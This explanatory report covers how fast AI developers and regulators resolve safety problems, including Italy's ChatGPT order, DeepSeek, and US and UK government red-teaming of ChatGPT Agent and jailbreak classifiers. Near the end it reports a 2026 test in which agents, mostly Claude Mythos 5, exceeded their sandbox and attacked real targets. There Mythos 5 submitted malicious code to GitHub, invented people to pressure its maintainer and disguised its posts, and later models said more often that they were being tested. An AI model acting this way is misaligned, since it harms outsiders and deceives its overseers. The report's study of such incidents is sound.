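# How quickly AI developers and government regulators resolve safety issues

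## How response time is measured and who can set a deadline

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. Occasionally, one of these models has a safety problem, such as explaining how to make a weapon or breaking into a computer system it wasn't asked to access. A government may find the problem and ask the developer to deal with it, or the developer may find it and have to tell a government. The response time is how long this process takes.

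How quickly a safety issue was resolved depends on which period is measured. The US suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 ended in talks with no published timeline, so the dispute there is about how long a repair should take. When OpenAI gave late notice about Australia's Medicare portal, the complaint was about how long it took for anyone to tell the government.

In 2012, computer security teams usually finished with an incident in a day or two, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's guide for such teams. Recovery now often takes weeks or months because incidents have become broader and more complex.

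### Eight dates and the gaps between them

A safety problem can have up to eight dates worth recording. The table defines them and applies them to an invented case, in which a government tester finds that an AI email assistant is forwarding customers' private messages to strangers.

| Event | Meaning | Invented case | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The problem begins | 2 March, 09:00: the developer releases the assistant, which starts forwarding messages | – |
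| Discovery | Someone, at the developer or outside it, first knows of the problem | 6 March, 09:00: the tester sees it happen | 4 days |
| Notification | The party that knows sends the first message to the party that should know | 9 March, 09:00: the tester writes to the developer | 3 days |
| Acknowledgement | The recipient confirms that the message has arrived | 9 March, 09:20 | 20 minutes |
| Containment | A step stops further harm before anyone fixes the cause | 9 March, 10:00: the developer switches off forwarding | 40 minutes |
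| Remediation | The developer repairs the cause | 23 March: the developer releases a corrected assistant | 14 days |
| Closure | The authority decides that the matter is resolved | 9 June | 78 days |
| Public disclosure | The public can first read about it | 16 June | 7 days |

Counting from notification, containment took an hour, remediation two weeks and closure three months. The developer's spokesperson can truthfully say the response took an hour. A customer whose messages leaked would rather count from 2 March, in which case the leak stopped after a week and was repaired after three.

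The gaps also depend on different people. How soon an issue is discovered after it occurs depends mostly on monitoring. Notification then waits until somebody decides to report the issue and works out whom to write to. A warning that sits unread over a weekend can delay acknowledgement, adding as much time as a slow engineer would. Containment requires an off switch and someone at the developer with the authority to use it, while remediation requires finding the cause. The long final gap, between remediation and closure, depends on the regulator. In the invented case, 78 of the 92 days between notification and closure came after the developer had finished its repair, so the three-month total mostly reflects the regulator's time and is poor evidence that the developer was slow.

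Real cases often follow a different order. A developer may contain a problem before telling the government, and a journalist may report it before either has acted. Some cases also lack certain dates, such as a closure date when no authority has opened a file.

A short containment time isn't always a good sign. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that cannot see how far an AI incident reaches may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. A developer that contains an incident in an hour may have precise controls, or it may have shut down the whole system.

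### Who has to tell whom

A regulator that raises a concern with a developer can measure the response time from the date it wrote. If the law requires a developer to report an incident, only the developer initially knows when it discovered the incident, so the regulator has to accept the developer's date or investigate it.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of large AI developers, similarly separates incident reporting from incident response. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a US government workshop, describes reporting as a formal notice that typically goes one way, from industry to an authority, within a set time. Response is the work of containing the problem and recovering from it. It begins as soon as someone identifies the incident, and the company and the affected parties exchange information.

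Whether a developer has anything to report depends on what counts as an incident. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to settle this for AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. It separately defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

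A footnote excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. If the email assistant had forwarded those messages because a stranger hid instructions in an incoming email, the customers would have lost the same messages, but the agencies would not call it a control incident, though it could still be a cybersecurity incident. A law that copied this definition would set no deadline for that case. The agencies' document itself sets no legal deadlines, because its ten practices, including one headed "Notify Government", are voluntary.

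### Orders, demands for information and voluntary agreements

An official who wants a problem fixed by Friday needs an answer to the question of what happens if the developer refuses.

Some statutes let an authority issue a **binding order**, which requires a company to do something, or to stop doing it, by a date the authority chooses. A company that ignores the order risks a fine or a ban, although it can usually appeal to a court. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, data protection authorities can order a company to bring its use of personal data into compliance within a specified period, and can also ban that use altogether. An order can only address matters the statute covers. A privacy authority can act on leaked emails, for example, but has no obvious power over a model that explains how to make a nerve agent.

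A **legal demand for information**, often a subpoena in the United States, requires a developer to hand over documents or answer questions by a stated date. Courts can enforce the demand, but it does not require the developer to fix the safety issue. Pressure to fix it comes from what the answers may lead to, such as a lawsuit or an order.

A **voluntary testing agreement** gives officials early access to a model and a way to tell the developer what they find. They can request a fix by a certain date but can't enforce it.

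Much of the US government's work with leading developers rests on agreements of this last sort. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department, is responsible for this work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the former US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had by then ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

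The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI followed in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Officials can evaluate models before their public release, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The new agreements provide for information sharing "to drive voluntary product improvements", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

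The arrangement is voluntary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists evaluations, guidelines and agreements among the centre's tasks, but no power to order a repair. If a developer refuses to fix a flaw, the centre's testers can take the finding to another part of government, and the page mentions coordination with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Timing probably gives testers some leverage too. A developer about to launch a model has its own reasons to deal with a known flaw first, so the launch date works as a rough deadline without an official having to set one.

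CAISI has few resources to press developers. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In November 2026, CAISI had no permanent leader. UK AISI tests AI models for the British government and has run joint tests with CAISI. Despite its larger budget, it too has relied on developers' cooperation.

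### Reporting deadlines and repair deadlines

A reporting deadline is a legal limit on how long a company can take to report a safety issue after finding it, and a repair deadline is a fixed limit on how long it can take to fix the issue. A company can meet one deadline and miss the other by months.

Congress passed the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. Under the rule that CISA is writing to implement it, operators of critical infrastructure would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). These deadlines don't limit how long an operator may take to repair its systems, and they aren't binding yet. CISA missed Congress's deadline for the final rule and then aimed for September 2026. On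 10 November the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

Suppose the invented email assistant were subject to a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the developer's own staff discovered at 09:00 on 6 March that it was forwarding private messages. The developer could notify the government as late as 09:00 on 9 March and still meet the deadline, even if the assistant had kept forwarding messages for all three days.

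A repair deadline of ten days from notification would have expired on 19 March, four days before the corrected assistant came out. If the rule had accepted switching off the forwarding feature as a repair, the developer would have met the deadline with more than nine days to spare. Whoever writes a repair deadline therefore has to define what counts as a repair.

FMF, an association of the companies that would have to do the reporting, warns against reporting deadlines that leave no room for thorough analysis. A law can largely address this concern by requiring a short first notice and a fuller account later. FMF also warns that a duty to report cannot replace the ability to respond. This concern is harder to dismiss, as the three days of forwarded messages suggest.

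### Why a quick change can be slow to prove

Most of the leading American models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls and customers use them over the internet. The developer can change a hosted model for every customer at once, with no recall or installation. That isn't possible with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and people who have a copy can keep running it whatever Z.ai does next.

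Developers make many repairs to hosted models in response to jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a story or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. One common defence is a classifier, a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or reroutes some of them. Classifiers are useful in an emergency because a developer can tighten one, sometimes within hours, without retraining the model.

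After making a change, the developer still has to show that it works. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one refusal is weak evidence. If a jailbreak still succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes *n* independent attempts will see no success with probability 0.999^*n*, which drops below 5% only after about 3,000 attempts. A computer can run these quickly, but they test only one wording. It takes longer to search for other wordings, in other languages, and to guess what people will try once they notice the new defence. Testers also have to check whether the defence blocks legitimate requests, because a classifier strict enough to stop every attack will probably also block chemistry students and security engineers.

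Safety issues are harder to resolve in agents. An agent may fail only at the fortieth step of a task, after a sequence of events that the next test doesn't reproduce. NIST, NSA and CISA cite this unpredictability and advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. A developer who follows this advice will record a longer response time than one who restarts agents immediately without these checks.

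### Most fixes leave no public record

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened. If they are right, the publicly recorded cases are a very small sample.

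Publicly known cases are not a random sample. A case tends to become public because an authority published an order, a victim complained or the two sides fell out, so slow and acrimonious cases are overrepresented. A jailbreak that a developer blocks the day after a tester reports it usually leaves no public record. CAISI's evaluations could have filled some of this gap, but ABC News reported that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026.

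Public cases can also make fixes look faster than they are, because they leave out problems that nobody has discovered, and developers have little reason to announce repairs they quietly gave up on. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, so an average over the public cases would be a poor guide to how long a typical fix takes.

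## Data protection orders: ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek in South Korea

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there and brought it back on 28 April, after working through a list of conditions. This is the first well-documented case of a regulator stopping a chatbot until its developer fixed specific faults. The Garante later fined OpenAI, and a court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

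### The bug that started the case

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. The bug could also expose subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. A user reported it to OpenAI at 07:50 Pacific time, almost seven hours after the leak began, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine. OpenAI suspended the service, and the leak ended at about 10:00. The company fixed the code the same day.

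The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a data breach, and OpenAI met that deadline by writing to the Irish authority on 23 March. It was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland and assumed that the Irish authority would inform those in other countries. But a company with no base in the EU has to notify the authority in each affected country. Because 440 of the affected users were in Italy, OpenAI also had to notify the Garante, which instead learned of the breach from the press.

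OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days before the Garante issued its order on 30 March. The order mostly concerned problems that had existed since ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had not told people that it trained its models on their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for the training. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people. It also had no age check, although its terms required users to be at least 13.

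### Nine conditions and their due dates

The order gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is available again in Italy* (2023) reported on 1 April that OpenAI had immediately withdrawn ChatGPT from Italy and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke with the Garante by video on 5 April. In letters sent on 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked for the block to end.

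The Garante replied on 11 April with nine conditions (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). It would suspend the block as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven. The table compares the conditions with OpenAI's replies, which the Garante summarised in its 2024 decision.

| Condition | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how it trains models on personal data, including the data of people who don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Published the notice by 28 April | Yes |
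| 2. Let people in Italy object to this use of their data, whether or not they use ChatGPT | 30 April | Put a form online for people in Europe | Yes |
| 3. Let people correct false statements about them or, where that is impossible, have their data erased | 30 April | Offered a form and an email address, and said it was still researching correction | Partly |
| 4. Show users the notice before they register or return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up for existing users | Yes |
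| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Cited "legitimate interest" instead | Yes |
| 6. Let users keep their chats out of training | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form | Yes |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors by their stated age | 30 April | Blocked under-13s, but admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent had agreed | Partly |
| 8a. Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May | Sent five options on 31 May | Yes |
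| 8b. Start carrying out the plan | 30 September | Chose a supplier on 29 September and had run a trial by 20 November | Start date unclear |
| 9. Run an information campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview, notices in two newspapers and a web page | No |

The Garante found that OpenAI breached only the ninth condition. It never penalised OpenAI over the third or seventh, which the table marks "partly" because OpenAI's reply does not fully meet them as written.

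ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline. A spokesman said OpenAI had "met or clarified" the issues, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

One of the two remaining conditions was age checks. For these, OpenAI eventually chose Yoti, a company that can estimate a user's age from a selfie or read it from an identity document. Its selfie estimates were off by 1.79 years on average, a large error when the task is to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. OpenAI met the deadlines for submitting a plan and choosing a method, even though ChatGPT was already back online.

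The campaign ended in a dispute. OpenAI ran it without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected on 18 May and asked for a new plan within a day. OpenAI got an extension to 23 May and offered radio and television messages. On 22 June, the Garante said that these plans were also inadequate. OpenAI later explained that it had no marketing department and had perhaps misread the order. The Garante had given it just over a month to run a national campaign, which OpenAI couldn't complete without the Garante's approval.

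### Were the repairs too narrow?

The first seven conditions required notices, forms, links, a new legal justification and an age question. OpenAI could meet these conditions without retraining a model, which helps explain why the work took only 17 days. None of the conditions required OpenAI to remove the data it had already used in training.

Some of the new tools were also hard to use. ThePrint reported that people who wanted to object to the use of their data had to supply detailed personal information and evidence, including relevant prompts. Someone who had never used ChatGPT would have had to start using it to find out whether it made statements about them.

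False statements were the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it corrected errors where it could, for example with further training. Where that failed, it stopped the affected person's information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. This is closer to containment than to remediation, since the error may remain in the model. In its 2024 decision, the Garante described the accuracy problem as far from solved.

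It also left open whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training. This basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a genuine need that people's rights do not outweigh. The Garante's fifth condition required OpenAI to choose between legitimate interest and consent, so OpenAI could meet it by choosing either, even if the choice would not survive a legal challenge.

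The repairs did give people who didn't use ChatGPT a way to opt out, though. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing that they had none until the Garante intervened. Before then, a person could be in the training data without knowing it. A narrow repair in four weeks was probably worth having, provided that someone went on to deal with the remaining problems.

### Three years without a ruling on the merits

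The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It had sent OpenAI its first questions on 4 April 2023 and sent more on 6 October. OpenAI took about six weeks to answer each set. The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, heard OpenAI on 11 April and decided the case on 2 November. On 20 December it announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign.

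The Garante rated OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 breach as a minor violation, partly because OpenAI had quickly fixed the bug that caused it. The Garante gave less weight to the argument that the other violations had lasted only four months, because they had ended when it stepped in.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. On 21 March 2025, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Its reasoning became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026).

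The judgment depended on which country's authority should have decided the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed, ruling that any case without a final decision by 15 February should have moved to Ireland. She noted that other European authorities had sent their OpenAI files there.

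The Garante therefore lost the case because it was slow. It brought its charges only 20 days before the case should have moved. A final decision within ten and a half months of the block would have kept the change in Ireland from affecting its authority. That would have been quick for a regulator, but OpenAI had answered the last set of questions by 20 November 2023.

Italy's highest court has confirmed that the law limits how long the Garante can take to set out its charges, according to imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026). In OpenAI's case, however, the decision came nine months after the charges.

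The court settled the question of authority and did not examine OpenAI's other arguments. In a commentary, the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) questions the size of the fine but considers the underlying violations hard to dispute. The judgment also cancelled the six-month campaign, so OpenAI no longer has to pay for the one condition it failed to meet. The Garante had already passed the questions of accuracy and legitimate interest to Ireland in its 2024 decision.

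### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

In January 2025, millions of people downloaded a chatbot app from the Chinese company DeepSeek. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent the company questions about its use of personal data on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative on 10 February and acknowledged on 14 February that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The PIPC recommended a pause, and DeepSeek removed the app from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the chatbot was still available on DeepSeek's website.

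The PIPC then examined where users' data went, and announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent it to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, and the PIPC recommended that it delete those already sent. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, it would have 60 days to report what it had done to follow them. New downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension.

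The Garante had written to DeepSeek on 28 January, three days before the PIPC did, and allowed 20 days for an answer. The companies behind the app replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

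Italy's Garante issued an order against DeepSeek two days after its first letter, but it had nobody to negotiate fixes with. OpenAI had asked for a meeting within four days of the order against ChatGPT. A list of conditions is useful only if the developer accepts the regulator's authority to set them, or wants access to the market enough to comply anyway.

### Did the list speed up the repairs?

Twelve days after blocking ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI what it had to do, and 17 days later OpenAI had done enough for the service to return. DeepSeek's app was unavailable in South Korean app stores for more than twice as long as ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, and South Korea's regulator, the PIPC, published its recommendations only four days before the app came back. The comparison seems to support giving companies an early list of required changes with deadlines, though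 at least two other factors could also explain the difference.

One explanation is commercial pressure. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the block cut off all of them. DeepSeek lost only new downloads in South Korea, so it had less reason to hurry. The other explanation is that the PIPC had a different task. It traced the data that the app actually sent, and found a transfer that a list written in the second week could easily have missed. DeepSeek stopped that transfer two weeks before the recommendations came out, so it didn't need a published list to start fixing problems.

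The Garante's list of conditions probably saved time in Italy by settling in advance which changes would be enough. Without it, OpenAI could have spent weeks guessing what would satisfy the Garante, and the Garante could have kept adding demands. The conditions also came out of talks in which OpenAI had offered its own measures, so it is unsurprising that the company could meet them quickly. A regulator that wrote its list without such talks might get more demanding repairs but wait longer for them.

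### Dated intervals

The intervals below start when the regulator first contacted the developer about the problems. They exclude the ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023, which OpenAI had fixed before the Garante contacted it.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | DeepSeek in South Korea | DeepSeek in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 30 November 2022, at launch | January 2025, at launch | Unclear |
| Discovery | Between 20 and 30 March 2023 | By 31 January 2025 | By 28 January 2025 |
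| Notification | 30 March 2023 | 31 January 2025 | 28 January 2025 |
| Notification to acknowledgement | At most 2 days (1 April) | At most 14 days (14 February) | At most 2 days (30 January) |
| Notification to containment | At most 2 days (1 April) | 15 days (15 February), new downloads only | 2 days (30 January), by order |
| Notification to remediation | 29 days (28 April), first seven conditions | 87 days (28 April), when downloads resumed; deletion of prompts unclear | Unclear |
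| Notification to closure | 583 days to the fine (2 November 2024); 1,084 days to its annulment (18 March 2026) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Notification to public disclosure | 1 day (31 March) | Same day | Same day |

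## Flaws found by government testers in the US and the UK

In July 2025, US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for users. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day, though CAISI had no power to order it to do so. By comparison, ChatGPT's return to Italy under a legal order took 29 days.

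The figure of one business day comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in September 2025, but neither said how many flaws it had fixed.

### What the agreements provide

CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered models both before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that the US testers also planned to work with their British counterparts to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

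CAISI had renegotiated these agreements by May 2026. Developers often give it models with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses every dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place in classified settings. NIST's announcement mentions no time limit for responding to a report or fixing a flaw.

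The time limit in President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI applies to the government's access to a model. Under this voluntary scheme, officials ask developers for access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If testers found a serious flaw on day 25, the developer would have to choose between fixing it in five days, delaying the release and releasing the model with the flaw. Any rules for that situation would presumably be in the testing framework that the White House finalised in August. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

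Developers can also skip testing. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 around the start of September 2026 without first submitting it to UK AISI, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited by Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI can't report a flaw in a model it hasn't seen, so a dispute over access can delay both the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

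### The ChatGPT Agent flaws

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws when it later attacked the released version. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's testers initially thought nobody could exploit the flaws. After more work, they built an attack that succeeded about half the time and reported it to OpenAI immediately.

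OpenAI's "one business day" therefore starts with the report of a working attack. CAISI may have known about the underlying flaws for some time before then but thought they were harmless. A flaw reported on a Friday afternoon and fixed on Monday afternoon would also count as fixed within one business day. OpenAI doesn't give the date of the report or the fix.

The US government has confirmed the collaboration but not the figure. On 25 September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* credited CAISI with helping to identify security issues and referred readers to the companies' posts for the improvements. The referral weakly supports OpenAI's account, because NIST would probably not have sent readers to a description of its own work that it knew to be wrong.

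OpenAI took longer to fix a flaw that Aurascape, a private security company, reported in the same product on 4 August 2025. According to Aurascape (2025), OpenAI confirmed the flaw that day and patched it within two weeks. OpenAI may fix flaws faster when government testers report them, but the flaw CAISI found was also more serious. It could have let a stranger into a user's accounts, whereas Aurascape's did not affect customers' data.

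### Months of testing on safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began working with OpenAI to test the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. Testers with this much access can often tell a developer which part of a defence failed, so the developer should find the cause faster.

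The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. The testers could still find jailbreaks that worked across many requests. However, these required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user first.

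Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave US and UK government testers several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for jailbreaks. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day during critical phases.

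A fast fix isn't always the best one. One of these weaknesses was a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that jailbreak. The redesign probably took longer than a patch would have, so Anthropic would look slower even though its repair was more thorough.

### How many flaws did the companies fix?

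Neither company's account allows a reader to calculate the share of reported flaws that it fixed.

| Testing | Flaws reported | What the developer did | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | 2 | Fixed both | Within one business day |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | More than a dozen reports | Made fixes in response to some; gave no total | Not given |
| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's classifiers | Five examples, with no total | Patched one, redesigned the safeguard after another, improved its defences after two more, and was still working on the fifth | Not given |

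OpenAI says it "triaged" UK AISI's reports, meaning that it sorted them by urgency, but a company can triage a report without fixing the flaw. Leaving a flaw unfixed may sometimes be reasonable. UK AISI had help that a real attacker would lack, including an exemption from OpenAI's system for banning suspicious accounts, so some of the flaws may have been very hard to exploit outside the tests. A useful count would have to include how serious each flaw was and why the developer left any unfixed.

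The companies had little reason to publish such a count. Both wrote about successful partnerships and chose their own examples. The agencies left the details to the companies, and UK AISI also directed readers to the companies' posts. Anthropic admitted it was still working on one weakness, which a purely promotional account would probably have left out. The posts are good evidence that cooperation can lead to quick repairs, but they can't show how often it does.

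### UK AISI's test of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI had a safety issue of its own while testing how well AI agents could hack on simulated computer networks. It ran the test 122 times in total across seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the simulation, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

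In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

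The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. By then, the agents may have been active outside the simulation for three days, because nobody was watching the runs live. Before the runs stopped, at least one outsider publicly challenged the malicious code, and the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

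### Six days to tell OpenAI

UK AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), six days after discovering it and one day before publishing its report. Anthropic knew by 4 August, when Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted its response.

The delay probably did little damage at the two companies. UK AISI had already stopped the agents, and neither developer had a faulty public product to withdraw. An earlier warning could have helped other testers who were running the same models with their safeguards off, but the developers already knew about the danger. Anthropic had paused its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days before UK AISI's runs began, according to Forkast. On 29 July, Irregular, a private testing company, told OpenAI that models in its tests had reached the internet by mistake and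 attacked a real website.

A delay in telling GitHub could have done more harm, because stopping an agent doesn't remove the code and messages it has left online, and other people might still have run the code. UK AISI told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and worked with GitHub to remove the material and warn the users the agent had contacted. GitHub also suspended the account the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. UK AISI's report doesn't include the dates when GitHub and the users were told. The often-repeated figure of one hour therefore applies only to the agents, and the material they left could have stayed online for up to a week.

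In response, OpenAI promised clearer processes for it and outside testers to notify each other of incidents during tests, which suggests the existing arrangements were vague about this. Those arrangements seem to have mainly covered testers reporting flaws in a developer's product, but in July the tester's own systems were part of the problem.

### Repairing the test and the model

UK AISI attributed the incident partly to its own choices. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe it could not complete the task within the rules. UK AISI could correct these mistakes itself. By 23 October, it had done "extensive work" on security, sandboxing and monitoring, according to its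 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic noted on the same day that internet access was no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so faulty instructions don't fully explain its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in a simulation to find out why it attacked. Mythos 5 often concluded, through unsound reasoning, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less prominent problems.

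A quick change to a classifier would not fix this, because the behaviour came from the underlying model and UK AISI had deliberately switched the classifiers off. On 31 August, while still analysing the incident, Anthropic announced changes to its alignment and security work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often when UK AISI replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

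OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a day partly because they included ordinary software bugs, which engineers can find in the code and correct. No one can trace Mythos 5's deception of a stranger to a line of code, and researchers were still working out its cause almost three months after the July test. A developer's record on software bugs is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it can correct a model's behaviour.

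### Dated intervals

The table leaves out the 2025 work on OpenAI's biological safeguards and Anthropic's classifiers, because the companies gave no dates for individual flaws. For the July 2026 test, the intervals start from UK AISI's message to OpenAI, the only notification with a known date.

| | ChatGPT Agent flaws | UK AISI's July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | By July 2025 | 25 July 2026 |
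| Discovery | July 2025; exact date unclear | 28 July 2026, by UK AISI |
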